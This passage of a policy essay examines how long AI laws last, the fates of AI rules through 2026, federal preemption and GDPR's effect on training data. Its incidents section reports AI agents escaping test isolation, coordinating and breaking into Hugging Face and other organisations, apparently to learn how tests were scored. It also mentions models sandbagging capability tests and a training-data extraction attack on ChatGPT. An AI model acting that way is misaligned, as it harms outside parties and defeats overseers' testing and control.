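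Sunset clauses do not always end a law. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave officials new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two let officials obtain business records, and they used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress renewed both provisions several times before letting them lapse in 2020. By then agencies had come to rely on these powers, as Pierson's account of vested interests would predict.

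A useful law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats. It expired on 30 September 2025, the day before a government shutdown began, although nobody had concluded that it had failed. Congress did not restore it until November.

A sunset clause changes who benefits when a legislature does nothing. Opponents of an ordinary law must win a vote to repeal it, but opponents of a law with a sunset clause need only prevent its renewal. AI companies that dislike a safety rule would gain from this, especially if they were richer by the renewal date. The rule might also expire at a dangerous time. For example, a ten-year rule that took effect in 2027 would end a year before AGI if AGI arrived in 2038.

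Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring an independent review before the vote, or by staggering the provisions' expiry dates. They could also leave reporting duties in force when the restrictions expired, since the reports would help them decide whether to renew the restrictions.

### Temporary commitments between countries

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep society's options open before and after AGI. If governments had to divide power over superintelligence in a hurry, an end date would at least require them to reconsider the division.

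MacAskill and Rose Hadshar studied Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a possible model for governing AGI. The countries that founded it in 1964 signed only an interim agreement, under which the American company Comsat held about 61% of the shares and managed the system. Negotiations on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share of the governing board's votes at 40%. Because the first agreement was temporary, other countries could join a project that the United States dominated without accepting that arrangement forever.

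However, the United States needed foreign partners because a telephone call by satellite requires a station at each end. A country that led in superintelligence might not need partners. MacAskill himself suggests that whoever controls superintelligence might control nearly the whole economy. A promise to renegotiate would then be worth little unless other countries could still enforce it when the date came. He therefore also suggests strengthening the bargaining power of America's allies, for example by having them build more data centres and advanced chip factories.

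MacAskill means something broader by keeping options open than Winter and Bullock, who are mainly concerned with what a government can do. He is concerned with how many good futures remain possible, so he would consider measures that deliberately slow AI down, such as compulsory safety tests for AI systems used in AI research, or international limits on how many chips or power stations each country builds a year. He accepts that compliance seems very difficult to verify, and that such rules would probably need an international agreement, since otherwise they would penalise the countries that obeyed them.

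### The cost to developers

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose negligible burdens on AI companies, so taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. A critic can reply that disclosure duties are already regulation. A company that must report its safety tests has to spend time on the reports and may face a penalty for errors.

They estimate that the abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. This estimate leaves out the work of preparing what the emails contain. But frontier developers already do much of that work, and Winter and Bullock note that state transparency laws mostly require documents similar to those companies were publishing voluntarily. This makes the low estimate more believable, but also suggests such laws may produce little new information. Their main benefit may be that a company cannot stop publishing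 when its results become embarrassing.

The claim is most convincing for hiring, government testing and whistleblower protection, which require little of companies. It is less convincing for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are more burdensome than reports. They also accept that reporting rules could become onerous and that overly broad whistleblower protection might help employees take trade secrets. They do not measure what any of their proposals would cost a company. In the worked example, raising the cost of capacity from 2 to 10 would raise the required chance of acting in time from 26% to about 43%.

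### Defunding and misuse

Capacity can disappear as easily as a rule can. The federal reporting proposal did not survive a change of president, and a legislature can cut an office's budget without abolishing it. Establishing the office by statute would help, but trained staff may still leave if they expect their work to stop. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter restatement of the argument, thought it would be very difficult to build an expert staff at the Federal Trade Commission after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove its members at will.

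A government could also misuse this capacity. Bullock concedes that officials who are given new powers may see more problems as calling for them, and that he cannot promise nobody will abuse them. Winter and Bullock discuss a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for positions it took in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime emergencies. They point out that people might want the government to have these powers in a real emergency.

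They therefore favour measures that help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them. Being good at testing models, for example, gives officials little power to punish a company. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers.

This makes abuse less likely but also makes it harder to act in time. Winter and Bullock say that the most familiar catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligence, would call for fast executive action. If officials discovered such a danger but lacked the power to stop it, Congress would have to pass a law first. Congress can move quickly in a crisis, as it did with the PATRIOT Act, but supporters of preparation most want to avoid laws written that way.

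### Preparation as a reason to delay

Politicians may also treat preparation as a substitute for action, as they might with a weak law, and developers have a reason to prefer preparation to strict rules. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark (2026) presented radical optionality as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules. His interest in the idea does not show that it is too weak, but Winter and Bullock do not specify how much evidence should make a government move from preparing to restricting. Another of Bullock's readers called this decision the harder problem.

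Officials find it easier to wait for more evidence when the evidence they have is uncertain. If a model helped with half the steps of making a biological weapon, one official might see a warning and another a reason for further tests. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, delay may never look unreasonable.

A legislature can make endless delay less likely by deciding in advance what will trigger a rule. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law passed in 2027 could say that if a government test shows that a model can carry out a major cyberattack on its own, the developer may not release it until outside inspectors have approved its security. Officials would not need to persuade Congress to act during an emergency, and developers would know what to expect.

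If a law's rules took effect only when a model showed a dangerous capability, legislators would have to describe the danger before they had seen it. A test for cyberattack skills would not catch a model that was dangerous in some other way, and a developer might train its model to do badly on the test. An agency could update the trigger as it learned more, but companies would lobby to weaken it whenever one of their models came close to meeting it.

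## How long AI rules last, and what incidents do to them

A trigger that Congress wrote into law in 2027 would be useful only if the law was still in force when a model met its condition. The best evidence here on how long a typical rule lasts comes from a study of hundreds of American state policies. Section 230 reveals little about this, because people cite it for having lasted thirty years. Some AI rules have also already failed.

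### Close referendums

Comparing laws that passed with similar proposals that failed is a better way to measure what passing a law achieved than counting the old laws still in force. Counting would exaggerate the effect, because a state might have adopted the same law a few years later if the first attempt had failed. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made this comparison in a 2023 paper (Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reprints the abstract). He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly accepted or rejected since 1900.

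Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote probably had about as much support and opposition as one that won 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day might have decided which of them passed. If the two groups still differ decades later, the likely cause is that one group became law and the other did not.

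A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, because states had adopted some of the failed proposals later. Passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. That estimate allows for supporters who lose and try again. If nobody else would have revived the proposal, Freitas-Groff estimates the effect at around 60 points, though this requires a fairly strong assumption about how later attempts would go.

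Just after the vote, the gap between winners and losers is 100 percentage points, since all the winners will become law and none of the losers will. A century later it is about 40. Of the 60 points lost, about 20 come from states repealing winners and about 40 from states adopting losers later. A constant repeal rate would have been about 0.2% a year, far below the 10% a year that an earlier section assumed for illustration. In these data, early victories more often stopped mattering because other states later adopted the same policies than because of repeal, which sceptics about near-term AI policy emphasise.

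Gill and Lang (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same kind of design to study local votes on land conservation, and found that supporters partly caught up after a narrow defeat. Places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed, and approved about 0.28 more. Counted by the number of measures, supporters therefore recovered a little over a quarter of what they had lost.

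Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. A policy usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and few politicians want to spend time reopening the question. He found no evidence that voters came to like a policy after living with it, or that policies created their own support.

This counts somewhat against Pierson's view that laws last partly because they create groups with a reason to defend them. Each explanation may be true of some laws, since an average over hundreds of policies could hide a few with powerful defenders. If Pierson is right, publicly attacking a rule will prompt the people who benefit from it to defend it, whereas if Freitas-Groff is right, a rule is safest when nobody is thinking about it.

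The pattern also holds for important laws. Neither Freitas-Groff's ratings of a policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost predicted how long it lasted. Persistence was similar across topics and for policies from the left and the right. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums outside the United States showed a similar pattern, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

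### Why AI rules may last less well

Policies that received more news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected more people, tended to be less durable. The difference was modest, but probably few of those policies attracted as much attention as AI does now. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

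Attention to AI is also unlikely to fade as attention to a policy issue usually does. Hunting changes little after a referendum on hunting seasons, but if AI models keep improving, each new one gives legislators another reason to revisit the rules.

Some parts of an AI law may still get little attention. California took its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order, and the same number now appears in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. Politicians have argued much more about whether to regulate frontier developers than about that number.

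Two features of the study make it less reassuring to supporters of early AI rules. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force, so a heavily weakened law could count as having survived. He also did not measure whether each policy still did any good. He suggests that policies last so long politically that new technology may end their usefulness more often than politics does. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that obsolescence is the hardest objection for supporters of early rules to answer.

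How much this matters depends on how quickly the effect of an AI rule fades. If the effect has a half-life of h years, the share left after t years is

(1/2)^(t/h).

Freitas-Groff estimates a half-life of about 50 years for the policies he studied. The table applies that half-life, and much shorter ones, to a rule that takes effect in 2027.

| Half-life | Effect left if AGI arrives in 2032 | Effect left if AGI arrives in 2050 |
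|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 93% | 73% |
| 6.6 years (a 10% loss each year) | 59% | 9% |
| 2 years | 18% | less than 0.1% |

The formula fits his own data only roughly. A constant half-life of 50 years would leave 25 of the original 100 points after a century, but he found about 40. The losers did most of their catching up in the first years and decades, and the gap then hardly changed. If the gap had already fallen to 40 points after 20 years, about the lowest figure his results allow, the average half-life over that period would be about 15 years. About 80% of the effect would then remain after five years, though it might be somewhat less if most of the catching up happened at the very start.

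An ordinary policy passed in 2027 would therefore probably keep most of its effect until 2032, but an AI rule with a two-year half-life would have lost most of its effect by then.

### What has happened to AI rules so far

Governments have not held close referendums on AI, so nobody can repeat the study. The table lists what had happened to some prominent rules by early December 2026.

| Rule | Adopted | Fate |
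|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | 2024 | In force since February 2025; the EU added two prohibitions in July 2026 |
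| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier AI law (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | Still standing; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | By September 2026 | Still standing |

Some of what Executive Order 14110 started has outlasted it, so a count of repealed rules would understate how much of the policy survived. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute shortly after Biden signed the order. The Trump administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now relies on it to test frontier models.

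Colorado's AI Act was the first broad American law on AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. Governor Jared Polis published his doubts about it when he signed it. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that five other leading Democrats in the state shared his concerns and successfully pressed the legislature to delay it. Legislators moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

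According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, the developer xAI sued the state on 9 April, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, who promised not to enforce the law until the court had considered whether to block it. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

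The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with compulsory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. It covers the same kinds of decision as the old law and a wider range of software (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). People can still correct wrong data about themselves and ask a human to review a decision. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

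It is hard to tell whether federal pressure caused this. The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but Colorado Democrats had been trying to change the law for a year. It is also hard to say whether the law survived. Freitas-Groff might well count the replacement as a version of the original, although it no longer requires companies to prevent discrimination.

The EU's high-risk duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU postponed them to give businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which were unfinished. The delay became law on 27 July, six days before the first duties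 would have applied. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the European Parliament backed the delay in March by 569 votes to 45.

The EU delayed the duties by twelve to sixteen months rather than repealing them, and White & Case do not think the delay materially reduces the work companies must do. But Colorado also began with a delay. If the EU postpones the duties again before December 2027, that will be stronger evidence that it is abandoning them. The regulation that delayed the duties also made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people, and it gave the AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, authority over more of those developers' products. The EU is still negotiating its separate amendments to the GDPR.

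The rules that legislators weakened mostly affected the many organisations that use AI to make decisions, while the laws that remain intact mostly affect a few frontier developers. This pattern fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies are less likely to last when they directly affect more people, and it is encouraging for people who care mainly about AGI. The laws' age may also explain the difference, since none of the state frontier laws is much more than a year old. Companies may have tolerated these laws because they require little that the largest developers were not already doing.

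A crude estimate of the half-life of AI rules divides the time they have all been on the books by the number that have ended. By early December 2026 Biden's order, Colorado's Act, the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws had accumulated about 7.7 years between them, and two had ended. At that rate, the half-life would be about 2.7 years, and 27% of such rules would survive for five years. The result depends heavily on what counts as an ending:

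- If the EU's postponement counts as an ending, the half-life falls to about 1.7 years, and 13% would survive for five years.
- If Colorado's replacement counts as a continuation, the half-life rises to about 5.7 years, and 54% would survive for five years.

With so few rules, one more repeal would change these figures a lot. They also measure only whether a rule survives, not its effects. Still, all the figures are far below Freitas-Groff's 50 years.

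### Federal preemption

Congress could end all state frontier laws at once through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to reject the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but its supporters kept trying. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, recalls that Senator Ted Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, said in September that the idea was "not at all dead". Alan Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption.

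In November 2025 President Trump asked Republicans to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which favours preemption, reports that several House Republicans saw this as federal overreach and that the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill was not the best place for it. A separate bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

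Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, put indirect pressure on states. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that by May several other parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws.

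On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework itself imposes no duties and preempts no laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By then, Colorado had already repealed the Act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

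#### From a ceiling to a floor

Congress can preempt state law directly. The bill that has come closest to doing so began as a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which included a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The draft's new federal duties on frontier developers would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

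The draft was so broad that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan divided most of it into eleven bills and put the safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced on 23 July, the Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law.

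Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

Each proposal has been narrower than the one before. The moratorium would have covered state AI laws in general for ten years, the June draft covered only the building of AI, for three years, and the July bill covered three subjects. The November version would not displace any stricter state law. Freitas-Groff noticed that proposals defeated in Congress often return in a weaker form and then pass. Preemption has returned in weaker forms but has not yet passed.

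The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws with a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. At a panel debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that everyone on the panel, including the CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, thought AI needed more oversight.

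If Congress had passed the June draft at the start of 2027, both the freeze and the federal duties would have ended at the start of 2030. If AGI arrived in 2032, neither would be in force unless Congress had renewed them, and states would have had only two years to write new laws.

A floor would give rules on frontier developers a better chance of lasting. If three states each have a law with the 59% chance of lasting five years used above, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one law lasts is about 93%. One surviving law may be enough, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California. The chances are not really independent, though, since the same companies lobby against all three laws and Congress could still replace the floor with a ceiling. People who think early rules are mistaken have reason to worry about a floor, because a bad rule would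 also have three chances to survive.

In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warns that delay may make preemption harder as states pass more, and more varied, laws. This is a plausible case of path dependence, though the election may have affected the outcome more than the number of state laws did. So far, no federal action has displaced a state frontier law.

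### Incidents in 2026

Supporters of weak early rules hope that a frightening incident will persuade politicians to do more. Several occurred in 2026. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that it caused alarm before any accident had happened. National Law Review describes reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs. The order Trump eventually signed made testing voluntary.

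The most serious incident came in July. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July, according to its incident report, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. In August, an investigation by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was probably to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

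Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic then announced, on 30 July, that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Both companies paused some of their training or testing.

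These incidents are a better test of how governments respond than the alarm over Mythos, because AI systems had actually attacked outsiders without permission. But the damage was limited and the companies regained control, so the incidents are a poor guide to what governments would do after a catastrophe.

### How governments responded

The main public responses fall into two groups. In some, officials used powers or bodies they already had. In others, they created something new.

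| Response in 2026 | Power or body used |
|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (September) | Existing: congressional oversight |
| The FTC investigated OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (confirmed 30 September) | Existing: consumer protection and competition powers |
| New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks (5 October) | Existing: council oversight |
| The United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents (25 September) | New |
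| President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September) | New |
| Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (4 October) | New |
| Members of the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (November) | New |

The existing bodies can compel people to cooperate, at least in Washington. The FTC can demand documents from a company, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Democrats will chair those committees from January and, according to Lau and colleagues, plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

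The new arrangements have much less legal power. Under the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. The House caucus plans to respond quickly to incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what caused them. It can advise Congress but cannot order a developer to do anything.

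Existing bodies were not much faster than new ones. Hawley began his inquiry about eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Trump signed the Accord about three weeks later. By the start of December, more than four months after the attack, Congress had passed no new duty for frontier developers. Trahan's existing draft bill may still prove useful, because adding a clause to a bill is easier than writing a new one. Tokson and colleagues make a similar argument about existing laws. According to Politico, the revised bill would require more incident reports, and would add disclosure and audits for developers whose AI systems help to build their successors.

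The comparison cannot show that existing powers work better. The July attack may not have prompted all of the responses. Axios reports that the FTC's investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The agreement with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development. None of the investigations has produced a public result, and no similar country without these institutions faced the same attack.

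The effect of the incidents is also hard to separate from that of the election. Before the attack began on 11 July, Polis had replaced Colorado's law, the EU had signed its postponement and the FTC had proposed its statement. Since then, the leading federal bill has become friendlier to strict state laws. The incidents may have contributed to this by making politicians more cautious, but Trahan released the new version only after her party had won control of Congress.

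Officials can act quickly when they already have strong powers, as the controls on exports of AI chips to China show. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. On 29 October the *New York Times* published new evidence about the company. Within 25 days, and without needing a new law, the Commerce Department had closed a loophole for renting restricted chips abroad and put Megaspeed on its list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology.

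But Commerce already had these powers when its agents were investigating Megaspeed in 2025. According to the *Times*, the agents stopped investigating after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Officials used the powers against Megaspeed only after a public scandal. This matters for the previous section's estimate of the chance of acting in time, because it suggests that political will may be as uncertain as the warning itself.

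If attention fades after an incident, laws are likely to outlast voluntary promises. A statute stays in force until someone wins a vote to repeal it, even if people lose interest in it. But the White House Accord depends on companies continuing to pay auditors and on officials continuing to ask for the results. Freitas-Groff's explanation for why laws last is therefore a reason to expect the Accord to weaken once the attack on Hugging Face is no longer news.

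## Whether privacy law changes which AI systems get built

The GDPR is older than any of the AI rules in the previous section. It has applied since May 2018, four and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and regulators have since used it against systems its drafters did not foresee. It is therefore a good candidate to still be in force when AGI arrives. Whether it affects frontier development depends on how much the best models need data about people.

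### Where personal data enters a model

Large language models are first trained on huge collections of text, mostly copied from public web pages. These pages include personal data that developers seldom want, such as addresses, CVs, old forum arguments and news about people who are not famous. While learning to predict the next word, a model sometimes memorises whole passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and began producing text from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some containing real people's contact details.

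User conversations come in later, when developers teach a model to be useful. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI used tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from its customers, to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Developers have since wanted more of this data. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out. (Developers also keep conversations to detect misuse, which is a separate purpose.)

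Some systems need specialised personal data, such as faces or health records. British researchers trained a model called Foresight on the health records of about 57 million people in England to predict what illnesses patients would develop. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after family doctors' representatives objected that the records came from a collection meant for Covid-19 research.

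### How much frontier progress depends on it

Nobody can build Foresight without health records, but a frontier language model needs web text mainly for its language and knowledge, not for the private details in it. A scaling law gives a rough idea of what losing some of the text would cost. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated a model's average error in predicting text as

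L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024. If privacy law removed 10% of the text, the error would rise from about 1.820 to 1.822. The developer could undo this by making the model 18% larger, which would take about 6% more training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, 6% is about two weeks' growth.

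This calculation is crude. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models, and it treats all text as equally useful. If most of the missing text were in Danish, the model would become much worse at Danish. A larger model also costs more to run. But losing a tenth of the text would delay a frontier developer by six months only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of more than ten.

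Much recent progress has also come from training that involves little personal data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) by giving mathematics and programming problems to a model that had already learned from text, and rewarding it when a program confirmed its answers. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers also train on synthetic text, which other models write. About 40% of the data mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4 model (2024) was synthetic. Synthetic text does not remove the need for personal data altogether, because the models that write it learned from the web.

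User conversations may be harder to replace, since they show what people try to do with a model and where it fails. In September 2025 the maker of the coding tool Cursor reported that it had retrained its autocomplete model using data on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Developers may also run out of other data. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that they would exhaust the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If records of people using AI at work prove to be the best data for training systems to do that work, privacy law could matter much more to the arrival of AGI than it does now.

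### The legitimate interest test

A European developer cannot realistically ask everyone who has ever written on the web for consent. ilsoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso* (2026) points out that the GDPR never made consent the only option, since Article 6 lists six legal grounds. The one that developers usually need is legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f). European Law Blog explains that the company must prove three things, and that failing on any of them makes the processing unlawful:

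- Legitimacy: it pursues an interest that is lawful, real rather than speculative, and precisely stated.
- Necessity: it needs to process the data to serve that interest, and no suitable alternative would interfere less with people's rights.
- Balancing: the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

Suppose a company wants to train a home-repair assistant on posts from a public forum. "Improving our products" would be too vague an interest, but "answering questions about household repairs" might be precise enough. The company would then have to consider whether fewer posts, or posts without usernames, would work as well. Finally, it would have to ask whether the posters could have expected this use, whether any were children, and how much harm the model could do by repeating what they wrote. A company training a general-purpose model on the whole web would find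 each step harder, because it could not say in advance what the model would be for or whose data it would use.

### Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can in principle support both developing and deploying a model, but not by default. Its examples were a conversational assistant and a system for detecting cyberattacks. According to European Law Blog, the Board also wants regulators to distinguish the risks to people whose data was used to build a model from the risks to people whose data the model processes in use.

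A developer is more likely to pass the balancing test if it reduces the effect on people. It can leave out websites that contain a lot of sensitive information, respect sites' opt-outs from scraping, replace names before training, or let people object in advance. These measures change the data set, but a developer can take most of them and still train a frontier model.

The Board also considered what should happen if a developer trained a model unlawfully. A regulator can fine the company or order it to delete the data and, where proportionate, the model itself. This is the most direct way the GDPR could affect frontier development, since a developer that lost its best model might need months and a great deal of compute to replace it. However, if the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation,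 even though the training was unlawful.

Existing privacy law kept Europeans' posts out of Meta's models for about eleven months, but there is little sign that it delayed the models themselves. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta postponed plans to train on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it still released Llama 3.1 the following month. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop the training, accepting Meta's legitimate interest, and Meta went ahead. The law also made Meta reluctant to offer its newest products in Europe, where it withheld versions of Llama that could process images, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

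### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the most drastic early action against a frontier developer. On 31 March 2023 it announced an order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for using personal data in training, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

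The service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more information about its training data, added an age check and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data. A few days earlier it had let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. Pressure from Italy may have contributed to this, in which case a national regulator helped change a frontier developer's practice worldwide. But OpenAI did not withdraw or retrain GPT-4, which it had released two weeks before the order.

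In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers, comparing more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks. A later version with more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Neither version provides evidence of a lasting loss in productivity, and both concern the use of AI rather than its development.

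In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis and for not adequately informing people. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate and nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy over the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had meanwhile opened an office in Ireland, which made the Irish regulator responsible for overseeing most of its later conduct under the GDPR. The case led to a month's interruption and some new controls for users, but no penalty remains in force.

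### From Article 88c to Article 88 bis

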